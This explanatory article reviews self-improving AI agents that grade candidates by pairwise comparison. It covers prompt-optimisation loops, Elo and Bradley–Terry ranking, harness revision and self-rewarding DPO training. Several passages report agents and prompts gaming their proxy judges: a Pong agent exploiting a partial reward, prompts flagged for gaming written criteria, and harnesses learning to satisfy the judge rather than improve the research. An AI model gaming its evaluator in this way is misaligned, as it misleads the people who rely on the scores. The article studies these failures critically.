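# Self-improving AI agents that grade themselves by pairwise comparison

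## How an agent can improve without an outside score

An AI agent is a language model that uses instructions, tools and memory to take one action after another until it finishes a task. A self-improving agent also changes its own instructions, the program that surrounds the model, or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Many of these systems use an outside score to check whether a change helped, such as the share of test questions the agent gets right. Others instead show a language model two candidates, have it pick the better one, and continue from there.

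The model that makes this choice is the comparator, and it stands in for the missing score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as producing a version that is better according to some evaluator, and traces the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator. A loop without an outside score still has an evaluator, which is either the agent's own language model or a different one.

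### One loop, step by step

The simplest thing for an agent to change is its prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to do a task. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that improves the prompt without using correct answers. The agent starts with a plain prompt and answers three questions from the task. A model then reads the prompt and the answers, looks for weaknesses and writes a revised prompt, which the agent uses to answer the same questions again. A comparator reads both sets of answers alongside a statement of what the task requires and picks the set that meets it better. The loop keeps the prompt that produced the better set and starts the next round from it. After ten rounds, it returns the prompt it has kept.

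Each version of the prompt is a candidate. The current one is the parent, the revision is the child, and the step that accepts or rejects the child is the gate. The same terms apply when the candidate is a program or a set of weights.

A round takes eight model calls: one to write the child, three to answer the questions and four to compare. The whole run costs about 15 cents per dataset. Xiang and colleagues then marked the finished prompts against correct answers, which the loop never used, on five benchmarks with the small model GPT-4o-mini answering. The prompts averaged 66.9. A standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning got 63.8, and the best rival method, which had used correct answers throughout its search, got 66.6 at thirty times the cost. The 0.3-point lead is best read as a tie, but matching that method without correct answers is already a good reason to take these loops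 seriously.

Other designs keep a pool of candidates instead of a single survivor. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a loop in which each round draws two prompts from the pool, compares their outputs, and rewrites the loser using the comparator's written criticism. The rewritten prompt then joins the pool. Keeping a pool also requires choosing which candidate to use as the next parent, so *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle as propose, accept or reject, and select. A comparator can take over only the accept-or-reject step, or the selection step as well.

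### Why the outside score is often missing

An external reward is a number, r, that measures how good a candidate is and that the agent does not help produce. It can come from running a test suite on a program or from a panel of human raters. The usual gate accepts the child when r(child) > r(parent).

A trustworthy r is expensive because it requires expertise and clean labelled examples. Liu and colleagues point out that labelling a single example can cost more than running the agent. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges*, their survey of model-based evaluation, that human ratings are slow to collect in volume. For tasks such as writing a poem or an advertisement, there may be no correct answer to score against.

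For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the scoring formula either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where someone would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. If the rule is only rough, the robot may learn to satisfy it without doing the task as intended. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) likewise argues that hand-written rewards introduce a bias that training then exploits. An outside score can therefore be a bad one, and a comparator has to beat the score that a team could realistically build.

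### Why "which is better?" may be the easier question

A marker comparing two answers only has to decide which is better, whereas one scoring answers out of ten has to keep the same idea of what a seven is from one answer to the next. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Language models show a similar pattern. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values. The scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers, and a tie gives the gate no basis for choosing. When the same model saw both answers and chose the better one, with ties still allowed, ties fell to 3.9%. Its share of the possible gain over random choice rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where the scores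 had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could detect differences that its scores did not show. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, since 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, and comparison did not always help when the model had to choose among four answers. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which samples many solutions to a problem and picks one, also found an advantage for comparison, which reached 50% against 41% for separate scores when the candidates were of matched quality.

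Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report evidence against pairwise comparison in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They tested distractors, which are features that judges tend to favour even though they do not make an answer better. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases, and separate scores in only 9%. Putting two answers side by side seems to magnify their differences, including irrelevant ones.

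Forced choice can also produce inconsistent winners when two answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports on two small OpenAI models whose scores for two sets of answers differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When the models had to choose between answers, the winner changed on repeated comparisons for many questions with almost no gap in scores. This matters for a gate because a child that differs from its parent by one small edit will often produce nearly the same answers.

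The advantage of comparisons also depends on what the judge assesses. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), separate scores for one particular trait of the advice needed about seven judge calls per candidate to be as reliable as comparisons were with 1.6. Separate scores for general quality were steadier to begin with. A builder therefore has to check whether comparing is easier than scoring for each judge and task.

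### Four choices about the comparator

Builders can train a comparator or prompt an ordinary language model to act as one. The prompted model receives two candidates and a question, perhaps with a few examples. Liu and colleagues use a prompted comparator. A trained comparator learns from earlier verdicts. It is often a preference model, which gives each candidate a number and prefers the one with the larger number. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) instead trains a judge to compare candidates directly, using the judge's own verdicts on synthetic examples. Prompting needs no training data, but the builder has to rely on whatever standards the model already has.

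The comparator may be the agent's own model or a different one. In their main prompt experiments, Liu and colleagues let each model judge its own work, then used judges from two other model families to check that the gains did not come from models favoring their own work. A loop can work well even when one model fills every role. On a navigation benchmark, Xiang and colleagues got their best result, 97.8, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, answered the questions and compared the answers. That was an easy test, though, because the run lasted ten rounds and the task had definite answers.

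The comparator can stay frozen or change during the loop. Chen and colleagues' survey draws a similar main distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also alters the criteria. The distinction is not sharp, because a comparator with frozen weights can still apply changing criteria. In one such variant that Liu and colleagues tested, a model call picks every ten rounds which of three instructions the comparator will follow: judge the final answer, judge the answer and its reasoning, or judge overall strength. Over a run, the choice tended to move towards overall strength.

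Finally, the comparator can compare either outputs or versions of the agent. In the running example, it is given only answers. Singhal and colleagues withheld the prompts so that the comparator would judge each prompt only by what it produced. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) compares versions of a coding agent before their test runs have finished, which gives the search a much faster signal. Comparing outputs is slower because both versions must first produce them. The builder must also decide how to combine several verdicts into one decision about the version, as Liu and colleagues' gate does by taking a vote over three examples.

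### From verdicts to a scale

One verdict is enough to run a gate. A loop with a pool of candidates needs a ranking, though, and it has to build one from scattered verdicts. The standard tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every candidate a hidden score, a for candidate A and b for candidate B, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the child has a score of 1 and the parent a score of 0, the child should win 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. With equal scores, it should win half. The expected win rate depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. The scores can therefore rank candidates but can't show whether any of them is good.

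Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the full set of observed verdicts most probable. Two candidates that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the opponents they share. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) relies on this to avoid comparing every pair, which would take 44,850 comparisons for 300 items. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* fits the model to the wins accumulated during its search and uses the resulting ranks to choose parents.

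Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in different units, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Liu and colleagues use Elo ratings and start every candidate at 1600. A child that beats an equally rated opponent takes up to 16 points from it.

All of this assumes that the verdicts reflect a single hidden quality scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C about 88% of the time. Li and colleagues note that a language model may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. If it prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. When one answer is more accurate and another is clearer, ranking them on a single scale also means trading accuracy against clarity. The formula also predicts that errors vanish as the quality gap grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this holds for people,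 so they assumed a 10% chance of a random response, which caps any predicted win rate at 95%.

The scale also measures whatever affects the verdicts. If a comparator consistently favors long answers, length becomes part of measured quality, and the scale can still appear to fit the verdicts very well.

### From human judges to model judges

The modern line of work began in 2017 with experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which a person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent was trained to maximise that reward. With about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave part of the judging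 to a model, which picked the less harmful of two responses according to one of 16 written principles. They trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used it to supply the reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers, so training the model also changed the grader. The prompt-rewriting loops don't change the model's weights and need no human judgments. Often the only human standard left in them is a few sentences describing the task.

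### The comparator as a proxy

A loop of this kind optimises for what its comparator picks, which is a proxy for what its designer wants, and the two may differ. Early on they usually agree, because a change that makes answers much better also tends to make them look better. But a child can win either by being better or by triggering one of the comparator's mistakes, and the gate treats both wins alike. In the running example, a revised prompt that told the agent to sound certain and lay out its steps neatly might win round after round while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

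Proxies of this sort failed in the early work too. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons came from a program that read the game's true reward, so errors in them did not cause the failure. The learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their preference model produced overly harsh replies, or boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to most hostile prompts. Later experiments have measured how the gap between proxy and goal grows as optimisation continues.

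Prompt-rewriting loops can also produce prompts that game the written criteria. Singhal and colleagues had a separate model inspect the finished prompts, and it flagged 37% of those from their own method for this. It flagged 86% of those from TextGrad, a rival method that works from written critiques, so the problem is not limited to methods that use comparison.

Xiang and colleagues are less concerned about bias. They accept that their comparator has biases but argue that these do not affect the overall trend, because each verdict merely informs the next round. This is hard to accept because, in their algorithm, the verdict decides which prompt survives, and every later revision starts from that prompt. Random errors may well cancel out over ten rounds, but a consistent bias skews every comparison in the same direction.

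## Choosing between versions of an agent by comparison

Many systems already use an outside reward to improve an agent's prompt or program. The most direct way to test a comparator is to replace the reward in one of these systems with it and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues did this in July 2026 with three systems. GEPA has a model read records of the agent's attempts and rewrite the prompt, while ADRS and ShinkaEvolve rewrite programs. All three change only the text or code around the model, not its weights.

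### Replacing the reward at the gate

GEPA normally uses labelled examples twice. Its gate scores the parent and child prompts on a few training examples and accepts the child if it scores higher. Scores on a separate validation pool then determine which accepted prompt becomes the next parent. Because labels are expensive, Liu and colleagues kept this pool to between 12 and 30 examples, fewer than such systems usually have. That makes the reward-based baseline weaker than GEPA would be with more data, since a search that selects on 12 examples will partly favour prompts that scored well by luck. The baseline still fairly represents the situation of a team with few labels.

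The new gate needs no labels. For each of three training questions, a frozen language model receives the question, the parent's output and the child's output, and judges whether the child did better or worse. The gate accepts the child if it wins at least as many verdicts as the parent, which means at least two of the three.

Suppose the comparator picks the better output 70% of the time. If its mistakes on the three questions are independent, the majority vote is correct 78% of the time. The vote helps much less when the mistakes share a cause, such as a bias towards long answers. A child that is only as good as its parent is accepted about half the time.

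The simplest variant, Direct, gives the comparator only the question and the two outputs. Two "few-shot" variants add three worked examples, and one of them also includes the examples' scores. The fourth variant, Adaptive Focus, chooses among three instructions every ten rounds. It starts with an instruction to judge the accuracy of the final answer. The broadest instruction, overall strength, also counts completeness, clarity and formatting. A model makes each later choice after reading the gate's recent decisions and some snippets of the outputs. It isn't shown whether the accepted children were better, so it chooses the next instruction based on what the gate accepted under the previous one.

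All four variants drop the training labels but still use the validation pool to choose parents. They are only half free of reward.

### Letting ratings choose the parent

Soft Elo removes the validation pool from the search as well. Every candidate has a rating, and the ratings determine which one becomes the next parent. When a child arrives, the comparator matches it against its parent and three random members of the pool, on three questions each. That makes twelve verdicts, and each one changes the child's rating R_c and the opponent's rating R_o:

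E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R_c)/400))

R_c ← R_c + k · c · (S − E)

S is the child's result, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the result the current ratings predict. The constant k, set to 32, limits how far one verdict can move a rating, and c is a confidence weight between 0 and 1. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For example, if a child rated 1600 faces a parent rated 1640 and c is 0.8, the child's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 10^0.1), or about 0.44. If the child wins, it gains 32 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.44), or about 14 points, so it rises to 1614 and the parent falls to 1626. If it loses, it drops only about 11 points, because it was already expected to lose.

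The search then draws the next parent at random, with better odds for higher-rated candidates but some chance for weaker ones. A candidate rated 200 points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

The confidence weight is the average probability that the agent's model gave to the words of its own response in the previous round. This is an odd choice, because it doesn't measure how sure the comparator is of each verdict. All twelve verdicts in a round share the same weight, so a clear win and a near coin toss move the ratings equally. Where these probabilities are unavailable, Liu and colleagues use Plain Elo, which sets c to 1 and k to 64.

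### Counting one method at a time

The prompt experiments cover five model configurations and four tasks. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that require facts from several documents. In HoVer, it judges whether evidence supports a claim. IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, and in PUPA it rewrites text without the private details. The best comparator variant matches or beats full-reward GEPA in all 20 combinations of configuration and task.

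But "the best variant" was picked from six after the results were in. If the six variants and the baseline were equally good and differed only by luck, the best variant would still beat the baseline in about six rows out of seven, or 17 of the 20. Anyone deploying a variant would also have to choose it before seeing the test results. The variants compare individually with full-reward GEPA as follows.

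| Variant | Validation scores choose parents? | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 11 | 1 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Few-shot, without scores | Yes | 8 | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Few-shot, with scores | Yes | 13 | 1 | 6 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | Yes | 17 | 0 | 3 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | No | 11 | 2 | 7 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | No | 12 | 1 | 7 | +0.6 |

Adaptive Focus does well, winning 17 of 20 rows. If each row were a fair coin toss, a result at least that good would come up about once in 800 tries. The rows share tasks and models, so the true odds are less extreme, but the result is hard to dismiss. Soft Elo's record of 12 wins in 19 is what one would expect from a method about as good as the baseline, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 19 tosses 18% of the time. Matching the baseline is a good result for a method that needs no reward during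 the search, though a more modest one than the headline suggests.

Individual results are weak evidence because the test sets were small and scores varied between runs. HotpotQA and HoVer had 50 test questions each, and IFBench and PUPA had 30. Soft Elo's ten-point gain on HoVer with the small model Qwen3-8B therefore amounts to five questions. The largest gain on mathematics was 20 points on a 15-problem test, or three problems. When Liu and colleagues ran Soft Elo on HotpotQA with three random seeds and the same settings, it scored 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2.

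The final step also uses labels. Each reported figure is the test score of the prompt that did best on the labelled validation pool. Even Soft Elo, which ignores that pool while searching, uses it to choose which prompt to report. This choice can matter a lot. In one HotpotQA run with the Direct gate, the chosen prompt was number 25 in a pool of 180, and in a run on AIME competition mathematics problems, it was number 2 of 45. A team without labels would have had to choose some other way, perhaps by taking the latest or highest-rated prompt, and the published scores don't show how well that would have worked.

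It is also unclear how much the training reward still affected which children passed the gate. The main text describes the comparator as a replacement for that reward, but the appendix places it after GEPA's own acceptance check on the training examples, and a child must pass both to reach full validation. If the code followed the appendix, the reward-based check had already removed some of the worst children before the comparator was used.

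The comparator increases the number of model calls, so any saving has to come from needing fewer labels. The baseline used about 2,400 calls in a typical run. The variants with a comparator only at the gate used 1.7 times as many, and the two Elo variants used 2.4 times as many.

### What changes with a different judge

To test whether these gains came from models favouring their own work, Liu and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B as the agent but used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4 as the comparator. Adaptive Focus had beaten the baseline on all four tasks when Qwen3-8B judged itself, and it won three with Haiku and two with Gemma-4. Soft Elo had won two, and it won three with Haiku and two with Gemma-4. Most of the pattern held, which is evidence against self-preference as the whole explanation. Adaptive Focus looks less dominant, but eight more rows of results on small test sets are too few to show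 why.

Soft Elo's score on HotpotQA barely changed with the judge. It scored 59.3 with Qwen3-8B as its own judge, 59.1 with Haiku and 60.3 with Gemma-4, against 77.0 for the baseline. The Direct gate uses the same bare question for the comparator but relies on the validation pool to choose parents, and it scored 77.2, 70.6 and 78.2 with the same judges. So the comparator seems good enough to filter children on this task, and the harm seems to come from also using its ratings to steer the search. A wrong rating does more harm than a wrong gate decision because many later rounds build on the top-rated candidate, while a poor child that passes the gate just wastes a place in the pool.

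Liu and colleagues also moved four finished prompts from Qwen3-8B to other agents and concluded that the gains largely carried over. The transferred prompts scored higher than prompts GEPA had evolved for each of those agents in four cases, tied in one and scored lower in seven. That is a demanding comparison, but some of the losses are large. The IFBench prompt scored 47.2 on Gemma-4, whose own baseline was 88.9.

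### The same gate on programs

ADRS and ShinkaEvolve choose parents by running a full evaluation of each program, which is often the most resource-intensive step. The Direct gate uses no reward, yet it beats the full-reward baseline by small margins in four of ten cells. On circle packing, where a program tries to maximize the total radius of the circles it fits into a space, the gate scored 1.94 against the baseline's 1.92 in one system and 1.88 against 1.79 in the other.

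Liu and colleagues list the baseline twice for each task, once beside each of the two judges. The baseline uses no comparator, so the scores in each pair should differ only by chance. On circle packing they differ by 0.13 and 0.12. The Direct gate's wins are smaller than that, so they may be due to chance. But on a task about scheduling database transactions, it lost by 7% and 14%, while the two baseline runs were within 4% of each other.

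The comparator worked much better alongside the full reward than as a replacement for it. When the reward still chose parents, adding the pairwise gate raised circle-packing scores from 1.79–2.05 to about 2.25 in all four cells, far more than chance would explain. Comparison also worked better than separate scoring. A variant in which the model scored each program on its own did worse than the Direct gate in eight of ten cells, tied in one and did better in one. If such a loop has to rely on a model's judgment, it is probably better to have the model compare programs than score them separately.

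### Comparing each version only with the last

Keeping a pool takes a lot of time when one run of the agent takes hours. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) do not keep one. They improve a harness, which in their case is a long prompt that specifies which sub-agents a coding agent should create, what each should do, what information they should pass on and in what order they should work.

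In each round, the agent does the task using the current harness and produces a folder of code, results and a written report. A comparator compares this folder with the one from the previous round. Another model then reads the comparator's verdict along with the earlier ones and writes the next harness.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm has no step that rejects a losing revision. The next harness always starts from the current one, even if the current one has just lost, although they write that losing revisions are "discarded or revised". The rewriting model receives a history showing that the last change failed, but the change is undone only if that model reverses it. The procedure stops when the share of tasks with a winning revision falls below a threshold.

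The main argument for this design is that it uses fewer resources. A search that keeps m candidates and compares all of them needs m runs of the agent and m(m − 1)/2 comparisons per round, or ten runs and 45 comparisons for ten candidates. Comparing only with the predecessor takes one new run and one comparison, since the old output is already on file. A ranking model doesn't need every pair, so the figure of 45 somewhat overstates the saving in comparisons. But the design still saves nine agent runs per round, and the runs use most of the resources.

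Lee and colleagues also argue that such local comparisons indicate which harness is better overall. Their argument assumes that every harness has a hidden quality, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between them. A harness that beats its predecessor more than half the time then has higher quality, and will also do better than its predecessor against every other opponent. The argument fails if preferences form a cycle. It also concerns the true win rate, while the loop uses a single verdict on a single pair of outputs, so a harness with a true win rate of 60% would still lose 40% of such tests.

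They tried the method on 30 machine-learning research tasks that a language model wrote from three job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmaceuticals. To test whether a better harness could replace more computation, they compared an agent on a "high" reasoning setting with a revised harness against the same model on its more expensive settings. After two rounds of revision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its harness won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model on its maximum setting. Claude Opus 4.7 with its harness overtook the same model on its more expensive settings after one round, and Opus 4.8 did so after two. With two rounds of revision, Opus 4.8 cost 23% less to run than on its maximum setting and 60% less than in a built-in mode that launches its own sub-agents. The harness did not make up for a weaker model, since Sonnet with a revised harness still did not consistently match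 Opus 4.7.

Those savings are for one run with the finished harness, but each harness is specific to one task, and reaching the second revision requires two earlier runs of that task. For Opus 4.8, a run with the final harness costs 1.69 times as much as a plain run. If the two earlier runs each cost about that much, all three together cost around five times as much as a plain run, more than the built-in mode's 4.15 times. The method saves money only if someone will run the same task, or a very similar one, many times.

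A bigger problem is that Lee and colleagues measured success with the same pairwise comparison, under the same six criteria, that had guided the search. The criteria cover whether the required files are present, the rigour of the methods, reproducibility, presentation, the organisation of the code and fit to the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus gave the final verdicts. Because all the agents were Claude models, using GPT-5.5 offers some protection against a model family favouring its own work, but not against flaws that the criteria miss. The judges also read the finished files without running the code.

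One published harness, for training a network to predict angles in protein side chains, shows what this feedback produces. By a late revision, it had separate agents to check that the numbers in the report matched the stored results, that the speed measurements were plausible and that the main program no longer just printed a greeting. A researcher would want such faults fixed, but a careful reader can find them without running anything. The win counts don't measure whether the network predicted the angles any better, which would have to be tested on held-out proteins. The 30-task result is therefore good evidence that the loop learned to satisfy this kind of judge, but much weaker evidence that the research improved.

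### Turning verdicts into a ranking

A loop that keeps many candidates needs a way to choose which pairs to compare and a way to turn the verdicts into a ranking. Elo updates take little computation. They adjust two ratings after each verdict and then discard the verdict, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model to the full record avoids this. If the opponents a candidate beat early on later turn out to be weak, the refit lowers the value of those wins.

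Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, use a Bayesian version of that fit. Their candidates are answers to one problem rather than versions of an agent, but the ranking problem is the same. The method looks for the set of scores θ that maximises

(log-probability of all verdicts) − (sum of θ²) / (2σ₀²)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The second pulls every score towards zero, and a larger constant σ₀ makes that pull weaker. Without the second term, a new candidate that had won its only match would get an infinite score, because a higher score always makes an unbeaten record more likely. The fit also gives each score a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks as the candidate plays more matches.

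The program uses this uncertainty to choose the next matches, by a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each candidate from the range of scores that are still plausible, then pairs the candidates with the highest draws. If a well-tested leader has a score of 1.0 and a margin of 0.2, a newcomer with a score of 0.5 and a margin of 1.0 will get a higher draw than the leader about 31% of the time. A rival at 0.5 that is as well tested as the leader will do so only 4% of the time. Comparisons therefore go mainly to candidates that might be the best, rather than to those already known to be mediocre. The program picks parents with the same kind of draw, and the model receives them with their estimated scores when it writes new answers.

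In Duel-Evolve, one model wrote the answers and compared them. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the program discarded the result if the two verdicts disagreed. On 150 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MathBench, accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten generations and eventually reached 94%. The best rival method, Feedback Descent, which keeps a single leading answer and tests each new one against it, reached about 72%. Part of that gap may come from the number of answers Duel-Evolve produced, which was twelve per generation, or 1,800 per question over the full run.

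The mathematics result is striking because the comparator was told to pick the answer with "the most convincing reasoning and final answer", and correct answers still ranked highest. The model was small (Gemma 3 with four billion parameters), and the questions ranged from middle school to college level. For this model and these questions, the most convincing answers were mostly the correct ones.

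On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a larger Gemma model scored 37.4%, more than 12 points above the other iterative methods. This result isolates the effect of comparison less well, because the comparator also received the results of running each program on a few public test cases. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method will amplify any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confidence over correctness. A better fit cannot correct such a bias, because it averages out only random mistakes and so estimates the biased standard more precisely.

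*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, from September 2026, applies the same kind of ranking to whole coding agents. A model rewrites the agent's source code, and a comparator then reads the code of the child and of up to ten leading versions, one pair at a time. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the wins and losses into ranks. It is regularised, which here means that a small number of imaginary results keeps a newcomer with few matches from shooting to the top or bottom. The search then picks version i as the next parent with probability

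P(i) ∝ exp(−α · r_b − β · r_a − η · log(1 + v))

where r_b is its rank by comparison, r_a its rank by benchmark score and v the number of times it has already been a parent. The constants α, β and η set how much each part counts. Benchmark scores thus stay in the loop. The comparator's role is to supply an opinion early, since ten comparisons cost about 44 cents with GPT-5.4 while a 50-task benchmark run with OpenAI's o3-mini costs $6.

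This work also checks the ranking against test results, which few others do. The comparator ranked 50 agents from a search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. When it read complete source files, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ranking by benchmark score, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation fell to 0.40 when it read only the list of changes. On TerminalBench, which tests long command-line tasks, the correlation was 0.72 across 20 agents.

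A comparator that reads code can correct a noisy score. During the TerminalBench search, the agent with the best benchmark result solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the agent the comparator ranked first solved 18. Over three runs on all 89 tasks, the comparator's choice averaged 36.7% and the other agent 28.1%, slightly below the initial agent's 29.2%. The comparator had found in the source code that the high scorer's main new feature, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default, which the 50-task score did not show.

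Judge quality matters most at the top of the ranking. GPT-5, a weaker comparator, ordered the whole set of TerminalBench agents almost as well as GPT-5.4 did, with a correlation of 0.71. But it ordered only half the pairs among its own top five correctly, while GPT-5.4 got them all right. Five agents make only ten pairs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a middling comparator is more reliable for discarding bad versions than for picking the best one.

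Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, ranks them through an Elo tournament. A model compares hypotheses in pairs, using a longer simulated debate when both are near the top. In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. New hypotheses have no answer key, so their ratings reflect only the model's comparisons, and only an experiment can show whether the higher-rated hypotheses are correct.

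### Would the agents have improved anyway?

Most of these studies compare the finished agent with the starting agent or with a reward-based search. Neither comparison shows how much the verdicts contributed. A capable model that rewrites a prompt or program may improve it on average, so a loop that accepted every change might also produce a better agent.

In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran a loop close to that. Their agent edits its own code for ten generations. At each step it reads records of earlier edits, including what it tried and which actions failed, and can run small checks on its changes. Each new version replaces the last, with no reward or comparator to select among them. The team ran two such lines side by side, one told to fix gaps in the agent's abilities and the other to improve how it recovers from failure.

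The average of the two final agents beat the starting agent in all six combinations of models and benchmarks. The largest gain was on TerminalBench, where one line rose from 43.8% to 55.1% but the other reached only 44.9%. Progress without selection is therefore uneven, and in one setting a final agent was slightly worse than the starting agent. Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that used scores on ten development tasks, and the agents produced without selection did about as well. Ten tasks are a weak guide, but the result still means that comparators now have to beat a loop with no selection.

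Liu and colleagues don't test this. None of their seven prompt-evolution conditions accepts every child or accepts children at random, so the comparator and the reward may have performed similarly partly because neither gate helped much.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* comes closer, because it repeats its searches without the comparator while keeping the benchmark scores. On Polyglot, with o3-mini running the agent, the search without a comparator reached 29.8%. With GPT-5.4 as comparator, it reached 35.1%, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all higher than the search without one. On TerminalBench, the search without a comparator did not improve on its starting score of 29.2%, while the search with GPT-5.4 reached 36.7%.

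GPT-5.4 is a stronger model than the ones that wrote the changes, so part of this gain may come from expertise outside the loop. Among the searches that were also run without a comparator, two used the same model to write the changes and compare them. On Polyglot, GPT-5-mini in both roles reached 31.6%, which is 1.8 points more than without a comparator, but this gain is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. On TerminalBench, GPT-5 in both roles reached 34.5%, a gain of 5.3 points, though this result comes from a single search.

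## Training a model on its own comparisons

The loops described so far use a comparator's verdicts to choose which prompt or program to keep, without changing the model's weights. The loops below train the model on the verdicts. If the same model also does the judging, each round of training changes the comparator as well as the agent.

A typical round starts with the model writing several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because it picks each word partly at random. The model then judges them, and the program labels the best one "preferred" and the worst one "rejected". Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updated model writes and judges the next batch. These loops usually don't check whether the new model is better before it replaces the old one. A mistaken verdict is also harder to undo here, because nobody can delete it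 from the weights as they could delete a bad line from a prompt.

### How a verdict changes the weights

The early loops train with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, DPO minimises the loss

L = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer w. The probability π₀(w|x) comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just before the round. The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the reference.

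This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a new kind of score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the older method, which trains a separate reward model and then maximises its reward r, minus a penalty for straying from the reference. They showed that the best model under that method satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + (a term that depends only on x)

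Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the last term cancels. The change in an answer's probability can then serve as its score, so training doesn't need a separate reward model.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The predicted chance of winning rises only to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach 73%, the preferred answer's ratio would have to be about 22,000 times the rejected answer's. Small changes to each word can produce this difference, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the rejected answer's probability stayed the same, making each word of a 200-word preferred answer about 5% more likely would be enough.

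DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders differently from the label. If the model's implied score for the preferred answer is 2 points higher than for the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 0.12. If it is 2 points lower, the pair gets 0.88. This is efficient when the labels are right. But when the judge mislabels a pair that the model orders correctly by 2 points, the wrong label gets about seven times the weight that the right one would have.

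### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train a model on its own judgments. Their pairs came from scores, not from direct comparisons. For each prompt, Llama 2 70B wrote four answers and scored each one out of five, three times. They averaged each answer's scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and dropped ties. DPO used only which answer had won, so a narrow lead counted the same as a wide one.

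The first of the three reported rounds used only seed data, which consisted of 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. The second model learned from 3,964 pairs judged by the first, and the third learned from 6,942 pairs judged by the second. A separate, fixed version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training.

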